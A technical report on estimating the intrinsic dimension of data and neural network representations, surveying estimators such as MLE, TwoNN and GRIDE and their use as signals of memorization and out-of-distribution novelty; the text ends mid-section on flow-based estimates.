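# Intrinsic dimension of neural network representations as a signal of memorization and novelty

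## What intrinsic dimension, memorization and novelty mean

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which the points vary. It is usually far smaller than the number of coordinates used to record them. Machine-learning researchers estimate it for images, text and the internal activity of neural networks. Some use it as a warning sign that a network has memorized particular training examples, or that an input is unlike anything in the training data. "Dimension", "memorization" and "novelty" each have several meanings in this literature, and results that look contradictory are often based on different meanings.

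### Points, layers and coordinates

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The new numbers are the activations of the layer's units, and the list for one input is the layer's representation of that input. Neuroscientists treat brain recordings the same way. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) describes the activity of N neurons as one point in a space with N axes, where N is the ambient dimension.

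Each layer of a language model produces one representation per token (a word or piece of a word). Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, follow a common practice and keep only the last token's representation, which can carry information about everything before it. The layers of the models they studied have 4,096 units, so each prompt becomes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. An image is a point even before a network processes it, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers.

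A wire bent through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because although each point on it has three coordinates, the distance along the wire is enough to locate it. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Jazayeri and Ostojic use the example of a ring. A single angle locates any point on it, but the ring may lie flat in two dimensions or twist through many more. They call the number of dimensions the ring spans its embedding dimension. Linear methods, such as principal component analysis, measure the embedding dimension, which can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension when the data is curved.

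### Dimension as a rate of growth

Nobody can see the wire in a cloud of a million images, so most estimators work through volume. Double the radius of a ball around a point. On a line the ball now covers twice the length, on a sheet four times the area, in solid space eight times the volume. Volume grows like $r^d$, and two measurements therefore give the dimension, as Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, set out:

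$$d = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

In a dataset, the number of points in a region stands in for its volume. If 10 points lie within distance 1 of an image and 80 lie within distance 2, the estimated dimension is $d = \ln 8 / \ln 2 = 3$.

Shrinking the ball turns this into a definition. Write $\mu(B(x,r))$ for the share of the data within radius $r$ of the point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

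$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the dimension of the data around one point $x$. Let $F(r)$ be the share of the data within distance $r$ of $x$, and suppose $F(r) = c\,r^d$, where $c$ depends on how dense the data are around $x$. Then $\log F(r) = \log c + d \log r$. Dividing by $\log r$ gives $d + \log c / \log r$, and the second term vanishes as $r$ shrinks to zero, leaving $d$ regardless of the density. Ma and colleagues write LID as the limit of $rF'(r)/F(r)$, which also equals $d$ in this case.

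The limit is a problem in practice because no finite dataset has points at arbitrarily small distances. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, arguing that a dataset has no intrinsic dimension of its own. A sufficiently wiggly curve passes through every point of any finite dataset, which would make the dimension 1, while the points alone have dimension 0. Intrinsic dimension is instead a property of the surface the points came from. The "dimension" of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is shorthand for an estimate of that surface's dimension, and the estimate depends on assumptions about how sharply the surface bends.

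A single figure for a whole dataset can also differ from LID. The two agree on one smooth surface, and Binnie and colleagues show that the other standard mathematical definitions agree there as well. But if the data form a line and a separate disc, LID is 1 on the line and 2 on the disc. The Hausdorff dimension, a standard definition for whole sets, is 2 for the pair because it equals the largest value among the parts, as Schulte and Rügamer note. An average of local estimates would fall between 1 and 2. Either global figure can hide a small region with unusual LID, and memorized items are often a small minority.

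### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved, of any dimension. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural data lie on or near a manifold whose dimension is far below the ambient dimension, which for images is the number of pixel values. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the hypothesis controversial but repeat two informal arguments for it. The first is that random pixels almost never form a meaningful image, and the second is that slightly changing the contrast or brightness of a real image gives another realistic image. They estimate an intrinsic dimension of 26 to 43 for ImageNet, against 150,528 pixel values, and 7 to 13 for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Each range comes from varying k, the number of nearest neighbours the estimator uses around each point, from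 3 to 20. The exact estimate depends on k, but it stays far below the ambient dimension throughout that range.

Images in a dataset probably don't all lie on one manifold with a single dimension, since there is little reason to expect a handwritten 1 to vary in as many ways as an 8. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) propose that images lie on separate manifolds of different dimensions. They estimated the dimension of each class and found that it varied widely between classes in every dataset they tried except SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

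Brown and colleagues also tested whether the data lie on separate pieces. They prove that a common type of image generator, which maps one connected cloud of noise to images, cannot cover disconnected pieces without also covering some of the gap between them. On MNIST, training one generator per digit class with the same total compute improved a standard measure of image quality from 19.1 to 13.5 (lower is better). Splitting the data at random gave 23.7, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, splitting by class made quality worse, and the researchers suspect that each class had too few images. From here on, "manifold" includes shapes whose dimension differs from region to region.

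The same images can have one intrinsic dimension as data and another as a network's representations, since a layer may remove some variation and keep the rest. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for a third, largely unrelated quantity, the smallest number of random directions in a network's parameter space along which training can still find a good solution. The paper's MNIST classifier had 199,210 parameters and needed about 750 such directions to reach 90% of ordinary training's performance.

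### What counts as memorization

A model memorizes when it reproduces or fits particular training items instead of the pattern behind them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes the classic demonstration for classifiers, in which networks learned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random labels in place of the true ones. With the training settings unchanged, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly. As the share of random labels approached 100%, the error on new images approached 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes. The difference between performance on training data and on new data is called the generalization gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the result troubled theorists because a network that can fit arbitrary labels does not draw on a simple class of functions, so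 that kind of simplicity cannot explain why the same network generalizes well when the labels are true.

For image generators, memorization means copying training images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) counts a training image as extracted when someone can get the model to produce an image within a set distance of it, without feeding the original in. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step. One portrait extracted from the model Stable Diffusion was at distance 0.031 from its original. A recognizable generated picture of Barack Obama did not count, because every training image was more than 0.3 away from it.

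The number of training images strongly affects how often a diffusion model copies them. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and drew 500 samples from each. The number of copies fell from 483 with 100 training images to 401 with 200, 103 with 500, and zero with 2,000 or more.

Measuring the distance between a generated image and a training image can miss partial copies. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, described "template verbatims", in which a model reproduces most of a training image but varies part of it, so a checker has to mask out the varying part to find the match. *Finding DoRI* (2025) uses "template memorization" for cases where the model reproduces only a background or a particular object.

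The usual test for memorization of text is whether a model can continue a training passage. In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Arnold (2025) gives the model the beginning of a passage and counts the passage as memorized if the model reproduces the rest word for word. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list several looser or more demanding definitions in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*. Approximate memorization includes paraphrases. Counterfactual memorization measures how much a model's predictions on an item change if that item is left out of training. This is closer to the idea of memorization, but it takes more compute because it requires training additional models.

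Word-for-word continuation can also mislead, since some text is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran the test on Wikipedia passages with the language model OLMo 2 32B. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data. It did so about a quarter as often for comparable passages it had never seen, so about a quarter of the exact matches on training passages can be attributed to predictability.

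### What counts as novel

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. For example, a photograph of a shoe is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on handwritten digits. A 7 written in an unusual regional style is rare, but it comes from the same source as the training data, so the classifier should handle it. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the classifier misread it, such as a 7 altered to be read as a 1, though a person would notice little or no difference. Ma and colleagues describe the attack geometrically, as moving a point into a region that belongs to the wrong class. In this report, "novel" and "unfamiliar" refer to out-of-distribution inputs. Rare inputs matter mostly because a detector that flags everything unusual will raise false alarms on them.

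### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector flags images that score above 6. It gives three memorized images scores of 9, 7 and 4, and five ordinary images scores of 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1. It catches two of the three memorized images, a true positive rate of 67%, and wrongly flags one of the five ordinary images, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all three memorized images but doubles the false positive rate to 40%.

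AUROC summarizes performance over all possible bars. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. The example has 15 such pairs. The positive case with a score of 9 is higher than all five negatives, the 7 is higher than four and the 4 is higher than three, so the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

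A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless when memorization is rare. If 15 of 10,000 outputs are memorized, the threshold of 6 correctly flags about 10 of them and wrongly flags nearly 2,000 others.

The false positive rate also depends on the choice of negatives. Cooper and colleagues set their threshold with passages that the model cannot have seen. With N such passages, the lowest rate they can certify is 1/(N+1), so a rate of one in a thousand requires 999 passages. The negatives must also match the positives in other respects, such as subject matter. Majhi and Bagchi tested for copying by checking whether a model's outputs resembled a given image more than they resembled random images. This test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 images that the model had not memorized, because outputs share subject matter with the image whose caption prompted them even when the model has not copied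 it.

AUROC also depends on whether high or low scores count as suspicious. If the detector in the example had treated low scores as suspicious, the same scores would have given an AUROC of 0.2 instead of 0.8. Anyone who uses intrinsic dimension as a score must therefore choose the direction beforehand.

### Which way the signal should point

In image generators, we would expect memorized images to have low local intrinsic dimension (LID). *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) describes LID as the ambient dimension minus the number of independent constraints that hold around a point. If a model can produce only one exact copy in some region, its LID there is 0. If it repeats a layout but varies the colours, it has a small positive LID, lower than that of the true data. However, simple pictures also have low LID, whether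 or not the model has copied them.

Wrong labels, by contrast, can raise the local intrinsic dimension (LID) of representations. Ma and colleagues argue that training moves a mislabelled image's representation towards the class its label names. It remains an outlier there, so the space around it needs extra dimensions to include it. In their experiments with 40% of labels wrong, the average LID of the representations fell early in training and then rose, while accuracy on test images rose and then fell.

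Most work on generalization links low intrinsic dimension to better generalization. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) argues theoretically that a fixed number of samples approximates a distribution more accurately when the distribution has fewer dimensions, which tightens the bound on the generalization gap. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that lower dimension correlates with better ImageNet performance across models. Low dimension is therefore a good sign in a classifier's representations, although it is a bad sign in a generator's output. These findings are compatible because the dimension is measured on different sets of points.

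For text, Arnold measured the dimension of another point cloud, the representations that a separate model, BERT, produces for the tokens of a single passage. Among passages that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data, models memorized low-dimensional ones more often than high-dimensional ones. Between ten and a hundred appearances, the small models showed a slight reversal. Above a hundred appearances, dimension made almost no difference.

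Geometry suggests that novel inputs should have high estimated intrinsic dimension. If the data lie on a flat sheet and an input lies 10 units above it, a ball of radius $r > 10$ around the input meets the sheet in a disc of area $\pi(r^2 - 100)$. Between radius 11 and radius 12, that area grows from $21\pi$ to $44\pi$, so the growth formula gives $\ln(44/21)/\ln(12/11)$, or about 8.5, even though the sheet has dimension 2. This works only when the estimator compares the input with stored examples from the training source. An estimate from a generative model instead describes the surface the model has learned, where a plain picture may score low no matter how unfamiliar it is.

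## Estimating dimension from distances between neighbours

We cannot directly observe the surface that a network's representations lie near, but we can easily compute the distances between the representations. MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE, the estimators that researchers most often apply to neural networks, need only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours. These distances are more alike when the data have more dimensions. The second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as the nearest on a line, but less than 1% further in a hundred dimensions, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its boundary.

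### From a model to a list of distances

The procedure starts with a choice of inputs, and the estimate describes only their representations. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 openly available language models. They kept the representation of each prompt's last token, from which the model predicts its answer, so each question supplied one point per layer.

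The estimated dimension also depends on where in the layer the vector is taken from. A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a running vector for each token, and each layer adds updates to it. Joshi and colleagues measured both the update from one part of the layer and the running vector after that update was added. The dimension of the updates rose to a clear peak and then fell sharply in later layers, while that of the running vector changed more gradually. A dimension reported for "layer 15" is therefore ambiguous unless the author specifies which vector was measured.

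*Less is More* (Ruppik and colleagues, 2025) uses every token instead of only the last one. It takes 7,000 random sequences from a body of text, runs the model on them, removes duplicate vectors and keeps a random 60,000 of the rest.

Removing duplicates is necessary because the formulas divide by the distance to the nearest neighbour, which is zero for identical points. Duplicates are common among language model representations. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token has no earlier context, so all texts that begin with the same token produce the same first vector. Near-duplicates remain after exact duplicates are removed, and they lower the estimate. If a point's nearest neighbour is at distance 0.01 and its second nearest is at distance 1, the dimension estimated from those two distances is about 0.2. A low estimate can therefore mislead someone looking for memorized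 items, because it may only mean that the sample contains a near-copy.

The remaining steps are mechanical: compute the distances between vectors, keep the k smallest for each point, put them into a formula and average the results. Comparing all 60,000 tokens with one another means computing about 1.8 billion distances, and this search usually takes far more computation than the formula.

### The maximum likelihood estimator

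Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, assumed that the density of the data is constant within a small ball around a point $x$. Write $r_j$ for the distance from $x$ to its j-th nearest neighbour, and let the ball reach out to the k-th, so that $k-1$ neighbours lie inside it. Volume grows like $r^d$, so a neighbour inside the ball lies within distance $r$ of $x$ with probability $(r/r_k)^d$. Differentiating gives the probability density $d\,r^{d-1}/r_k^d$. Multiplying the densities at the observed distances and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood of a dimension $d$:

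$$\log L(d) = (k-1)\ln d + (d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln r_j - (k-1)\,d\,\ln r_k$$

The best estimate is the $d$ that makes this largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat d_k(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right)^{-1}$$

Levina and Bickel derived the same formula slightly differently. They treated the neighbours as random arrivals in a growing ball, at a rate proportional to the ball's surface area. The density cancels out, as it does in the definition of LID.

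Suppose a point has four neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The logarithms of 1.3/1.0, 1.3/1.1 and 1.3/1.2 are 0.262, 0.167 and 0.080. Their average is 0.170, and the inverse of that average, about 5.9, is the estimated dimension. Doubling all four distances doesn't change the estimate, because it depends only on their ratios. Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give an estimate of about 1.3, close to the dimension of a line, which is 1.

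Levina and Bickel also showed that dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ removes the bias in their approximation. With four neighbours this lowers the estimate from 5.9 to 3.9, which suggests that four neighbours are far too few. With 20 neighbours the correction is about 5%.

To get one figure for a dataset, Levina and Bickel took the ordinary average of the estimates at all points. In 2005 MacKay and Ghahramani pointed out that maximizing the likelihood of all the points together, as if they were independent, leads to the harmonic mean instead:

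$$\hat d = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\hat d_k(x_i)}\right)^{-1}$$

Two local estimates of 4 and 12 have an ordinary mean of 8 and a harmonic mean of 6. The two means differ most when k is small, because a few points whose neighbours happen to be almost equally far away produce enormous estimates. With the $k-1$ formula, the expected estimate is twice the true dimension at k = 3 and infinite at k = 2. The harmonic mean avoids this by averaging the logarithms before inverting. On 2,500 points from a six-dimensional sphere, Binnie and colleagues found that the ordinary mean of MLE estimates became very large at small k, while the harmonic mean was much more accurate. Both means are in use, so published MLE figures are comparable only if they were averaged the same way.

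### TwoNN

Constant density is a more plausible assumption in a smaller ball, so *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point.

Let $\omega$ be the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The ball that reaches to the nearest neighbour has volume $v_1 = \omega r_1^d$, and the shell between the nearest and second-nearest has volume $v_2 = \omega(r_2^d - r_1^d)$. If the density is constant, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, which also describes the waiting times between random arrivals. The probability that $v_2$ is more than $s$ times $v_1$ is then $1/(1+s)$. Writing $\mu = r_2/r_1$ for the ratio of the two distances, $v_2/v_1$ equals $\mu^d - 1$. Substituting $s = m^d - 1$ gives

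$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}$$

The share of points with a ratio of at most $m$ is therefore $F(m) = 1 - m^{-d}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$-\ln(1 - F(\mu)) = d\,\ln\mu$$

To estimate the dimension, Facco and colleagues sort the N ratios, assign $F = i/N$ to the i-th, plot the left side of the equation against $\ln\mu$, and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope of this line is the dimension. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) restates the formula at F = 0.5, where it gives the dimension as $\ln 2/\ln\mu$ and $\mu$ is the median ratio.

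A shorter version skips the line. Since $\ln\mu$ has an average of $1/d$, the maximum likelihood estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i}$$

This is the MLE with k = 2 and the harmonic mean. For ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.30 at four points, the logarithms add up to 0.589, so the estimated dimension is 4/0.589, or about 6.8. The line fit, which must leave out the largest ratio because F = 1 there and log(1 − F) is infinite, gives 7.4 on the same data.

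Large ratios also distort the line fit in bigger samples. Facco and colleagues drew 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values, and the fitted slope was 6.05. Dropping the 10% of points with the highest ratios changed it to 22.16. The same trimming barely affected the result for a uniform 14-dimensional cube (14.09 before, 13.91 after), so they adopted it as standard. However, trimming can hinder screening for memorization, because a point with one near-copy in the sample has a very high ratio and is likely to be dropped.

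TwoNN gives one dimension estimate per dataset, and *Less is More* adapts it to give one per token. For each of the 60,000 tokens, the method runs TwoNN on only the token's 128 nearest neighbours. The resulting LID estimate uses many ratios instead of one, but it describes the token's surroundings more than the token itself.

### GRIDE

Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, extended TwoNN to neighbours further away. GRIDE takes the ratio $\mu = r_{n_2}/r_{n_1}$ for any two neighbour ranks $n_1 < n_2$. The inner ball takes up a share $\mu^{-d}$ of the outer ball's volume. Under constant density this share follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for random fractions, and the ratio then has density

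$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(n_1,\,n_2-n_1)}\;\mu^{-n_1 d-1}\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)^{n_2-n_1-1}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$ the formula reduces to TwoNN's. For most other pairs no formula gives the best $d$ directly, so a computer searches for it, which is easy because the log-likelihood has a single peak. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) also derives a confidence interval from the sharpness of that peak.

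Researchers usually set $n_2 = 2n_1$ and repeat the estimate at several scales. Schulte and Rügamer used six such pairs on language models, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th.

For the single point with neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, GRIDE estimates a dimension of about 10.5 from the first and second neighbours and 4.9 from the second and fourth, while the MLE gives 5.9. This spread is unsurprising with so few distances.

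### How precise the estimates are

Levina and Bickel approximate the variance of the MLE at one point as $d^2/(k-3)$, so the standard error is roughly $d/\sqrt{k}$. For a true dimension of 10, the standard error is about 2.4 with 20 neighbours, which is too large to distinguish an item with an estimate of 8 from one with an estimate of 10. With 100 neighbours, it falls to about 1.

Averaging the estimates over a dataset is much more precise. Nearby points share neighbours, so their estimates are not independent, but Levina and Bickel argued that n points behave like about n/k independent groups. Dividing $d/\sqrt{k}$ by $\sqrt{n/k}$ gives a standard error of roughly $d/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.22 for 2,000 points and a dimension of 10. In their simulations with normally distributed data, the theoretical error was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the actual error.

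A change from 10 to 9 in the average estimated dimension over 2,000 training examples is thus easy to detect, while the same difference between two individual examples usually isn't. This makes dimension more useful for following training than for testing single examples. Even with a small standard error, the estimate can be severely biased when the true dimension is high.

### Noise at small scales, mixture at large ones

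Using more neighbours reduces the sampling error and the risk of measuring noise, but it also enlarges the ball in which the density must be constant.

Facco and colleagues demonstrated the noise problem with 50,000 points on a flat sheet, slightly perturbed in 20 other directions. TwoNN gave a dimension of 2 on random subsamples of about 1,000 points. In larger subsamples the neighbours were closer together, and once the distances between them were comparable to the noise, the estimate rose above the sheet's dimension. They recommend computing the dimension at many sample sizes and looking for a plateau. GRIDE allows a similar check without discarding points, because it can increase the scale by using more distant neighbours.

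At large scales, curvature and uneven density distort the estimate, and the direction of the error depends on the shape. Binnie and colleagues compared the sphere with a set of rotation matrices that is also six-dimensional. As k grew, the MLE settled below 6 for the sphere and above 6 for the rotations.

A large neighbourhood in a network's representations can also include a different kind of item. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 10,000 Wikipedia passages that each ended in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. They ran GRIDE on the last token's representations with neighbours k/2 and k, for k from 16 to 512. Passages that end in the same noun have similar last-token representations, so they form clusters. With 100 nouns, there are 100 passages per noun. At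 k = 64, both neighbours can come from the same noun's cluster, and the estimate measures how one word varies with its context. At k = 256, both must come from other nouns, and the estimate measures how the vocabulary is spread out. As expected from these counts, the shift from the first measurement to the second began when k equalled the number of passages per noun, at every scale they tried. The clusters were less clean in the last layers, where only 20% to 40% of the nearest neighbours shared the noun in the most varied sets.

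The scale at which dimension is estimated can reverse a conclusion. At k = 128, Osman and colleagues found a higher dimension for nouns than for prepositions in ordinary text, but prepositions had the higher dimension when they used 25 words of each type, with 400 passages per word. The original sample had over 2,600 nouns with about four passages each, and about 43 prepositions with more than 200 passages each on average. At the same k, the estimate therefore mostly measured differences between words for the nouns and differences between contexts for the prepositions.

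No single k suits every dataset. Levina and Bickel averaged their estimates over k from 10 to 20 for simplicity, but noted that the best range depends on the dimension and the sample size. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) chooses a neighbourhood size for each point, large enough to limit the effect of noise but small enough that the density within it is roughly constant. Without such a method, it seems safest to report the estimate over a range of k and to distrust any finding that holds at only one value.

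### Estimating from mini-batches

Neighbours are much too far away when the search covers only a mini-batch, the small random group of examples used in one training step. Searching the batch is convenient because its representations are already in memory, which avoids a search of the whole training set. But in a batch of 128 images from CIFAR-10's ten classes, only about 12 others share a given image's class, so an estimate with k = 20 has to include images from other classes. In the full training set of 50,000 images, 20 neighbours are the closest 0.04% of the data.

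Houle, Oria and Xu (2026) point out in *Efficient Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Evolving Deep Representations* that such an estimate mostly reflects how the whole dataset is arranged. Their Nearest Distance Cache (NDC) stores the shortest distances measured so far between each example and its batchmates. Over ten passes through the data with batches of 128, an image is compared with about 1,270 others, so its 20 nearest are the closest 1.6% of them, rather than the closest 16% in a single batch.

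The network changes between passes, which makes old distances misleading. NDC therefore monitors the stored distances for a shift and discards those recorded before it. Houle and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with a known LID and on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It captured local properties that single batches missed. The method probably helps least early in training, when representations change quickly and stored distances soon go out of date.

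*Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lorenz, Durall and Keuper, 2023) addresses the same problem differently, with a method called multiLID. The MLE adds up the logarithms for near and distant neighbours, and in a mini-batch the distant ones may be very far away. MultiLID keeps each neighbour's logarithm as a separate number. With ten neighbours and eight layers, an image gets 80 numbers instead of eight, and a classifier learns which are informative. The result is no longer an estimate of dimension, and the classifier needs labelled examples of whatever it is supposed to detect.

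### Linear measures and spanning trees

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most and the variance along each. The number of directions with large variance in a small neighbourhood is an estimate of the local dimension. The difficulty is deciding which variances count as large. Binnie and colleagues tried eight rules on a curved six-dimensional dataset with 36 coordinates, and the estimates ranged from 5.3 to 11.1. The count also can't exceed the number of neighbours, so a 200-dimensional neighbourhood needs at least 200 neighbours.

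The participation ratio avoids a cut-off. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions of the whole dataset, it is

$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio is 3 for three equal variances and about 1.4 for variances of 10, 1 and 1. Like other linear measures, it reflects how many directions the data span, so it is 2 for a flat ring.

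The participation ratio depends heavily on sample size. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that with P inputs and Q recorded units, the usual estimate satisfies approximately

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

If the true value is 200 and the layer has 4,096 units, the estimate is about 160 with 1,000 inputs and about 66 with 100. This bias arises because the usual calculation includes products of activations that share an input or a unit. Chun and colleagues remove most of it by averaging only products of activations from different inputs and different units. They describe TwoNN as unaffected by sample size but very sensitive to noise. In the noisy sheet, however, noise makes TwoNN depend on sample size as well.

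Persistent homology dimension uses the shape of the whole point cloud. Its simplest form starts from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. For n points in d dimensions, the total length of the links grows like $n^{1-1/d}$. If quadrupling the number of points doubles the length, the exponent is 0.5 and the dimension is 2. At higher dimensions, small errors in the exponent cause large errors in the estimated dimension, since an exponent of 0.95 means 20 dimensions and 0.96 means 25. Binnie and colleagues found this estimator comparable to others overall but prone to overestimate dimension when the data are noisy.

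### Corrections for small samples

The formulas for MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE are exact only in the limit of many points. DANCo, an older method, addresses this by comparing the data with simulated samples of the same size. It draws these samples from a uniform ball of each candidate dimension and picks the dimension whose neighbour distances and angles best match the data. Using both helps because distances tend to underestimate the dimension and angles tend to overestimate it.

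*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) replaces DANCo's distance measure, which relies on the nearest neighbour, with GRIDE's ratio. The change reduced the average error from 27.7% to 17.6% on 24 test datasets with added noise equal to 40% of the typical spacing between neighbours.

They also found that DANCo can fail badly when vectors differ in length, as unnormalized activations often do. On simulated 70-dimensional data of this kind, it gave an estimate of 22.8. Matching only the spread of the angles, and not their average, raised the estimate to 66.7. On four trained image networks, the estimates from the two versions differed by 100 to 214 dimensions at the layer where the second version gave its highest estimate. On real networks, the choice between versions can therefore change the estimate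 by more than the effect a user hopes to detect.

Levina and Bickel had already objected to calibration on simulated data, because the bias depends on how the real data are distributed. For example, Binnie and colleagues report that estimators often overestimate the dimension of sets of rotation matrices, so a correction that assumes underestimation could increase the error. Corrected estimates are most trustworthy when the real data resemble the simulated data, which is hard to establish for a hidden layer.

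In Binnie and colleagues' own comparison, TwoNN and GRIDE were often accurate with 625 to 1,250 points if the dimension was below 6, while the MLE needed 2,500 to 5,000 to do as well. An angle-based method called expected simplex skewness did best overall. It worked well on high-dimensional data and needed little tuning. No estimator did consistently well on strongly curved or unevenly sampled data.

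### The estimators side by side

| Estimator | Input needed | Output | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | Distances to the k nearest neighbours | One value per point, or an average | Constant density out to the k-th neighbour | Neighbour search |
| TwoNN | Distances to the two nearest neighbours | One value per dataset | Constant density out to the second neighbour | Neighbour search |
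| GRIDE | Distances to two chosen neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th | One value per dataset and scale | Constant density out to the further neighbour | Neighbour search and a short numerical search |
| Localized TwoNN | Each point's neighbourhood, such as 128 points | One value per point | One dimension throughout the neighbourhood | Neighbour search, then TwoNN at every point |
| NDC | Shortest distances from past mini-batches | One value per training example | Stored distances still fit the current network | A small cache per example and checks for drift |
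| DANCo | Neighbour distances and angles, plus simulated samples | One value per dataset | Data behave like a uniform ball of the same dimension | Neighbour search and a simulation for each candidate dimension |
| Local principal components | Vectors of the k nearest neighbours and a cut-off | One value per point, or an average | Neighbourhood nearly flat, with k at least as large as the dimension | Neighbour search and a matrix calculation at every point |
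| Participation ratio | All the vectors | One value per dataset | Linear spread is the quantity of interest | One matrix calculation, with no neighbour search |
| Persistent homology dimension | Distances within subsamples of several sizes | One value per dataset | Tree length follows a power law | A spanning tree for every subsample |

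## Estimating dimension from a trained generative model

A neighbour-based estimator needs stored examples near the point in question. An unfamiliar input's nearest neighbours are all far away, so the estimate mostly reflects the input's distance from the data. This is why a point 10 units above a flat sheet got an estimated dimension of about 8.5 instead of 2.

A trained generative model can be evaluated at any point, so it can be used to estimate dimension even where no data lie nearby. The estimate describes the model manifold, the surface on which the model's samples lie. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to regions where a model assigns high probability density but almost never produces samples. Simple images unlike the training data can fall in such regions, and its method detects them by combining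 local intrinsic dimension (LID) with the model's likelihood.

### Flows, diffusion models and the score

A normalizing flow is a network that turns random noise into data, such as images, through a chain of invertible steps. The noise has as many coordinates as the image, and each image corresponds to exactly one noise vector. The flow stretches some regions of the noise and squeezes others, and the amount of stretching determines the density it assigns to each image.

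To train a diffusion model, a program adds Gaussian noise of a known size $\sigma$ to each image, and the network learns to predict what was added. This is equivalent to learning the score function

$$s(x) = \nabla \log p_\sigma(x)$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy data. The score is an arrow that points in the direction in which noisy data become denser fastest, and dividing the predicted noise by $-\sigma^2$ gives the score. If all the data sat at a single point and $\sigma$ were 0.1, the score at a distance of 0.2 would be an arrow of length $0.2/0.1^2 = 20$ aimed at that point.

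### Counting a flow's large singular values

The Jacobian of a generator is the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each noise coordinate. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. For example, a generator that maps $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(z_1, 0.001 z_2)$ has singular values 1 and 0.001, and its samples lie almost exactly on a line. Running the flow backwards from an existing image gives the image's noise vector. The estimated LID is the number of singular values of the Jacobian at that vector that exceed a threshold $\tau$.

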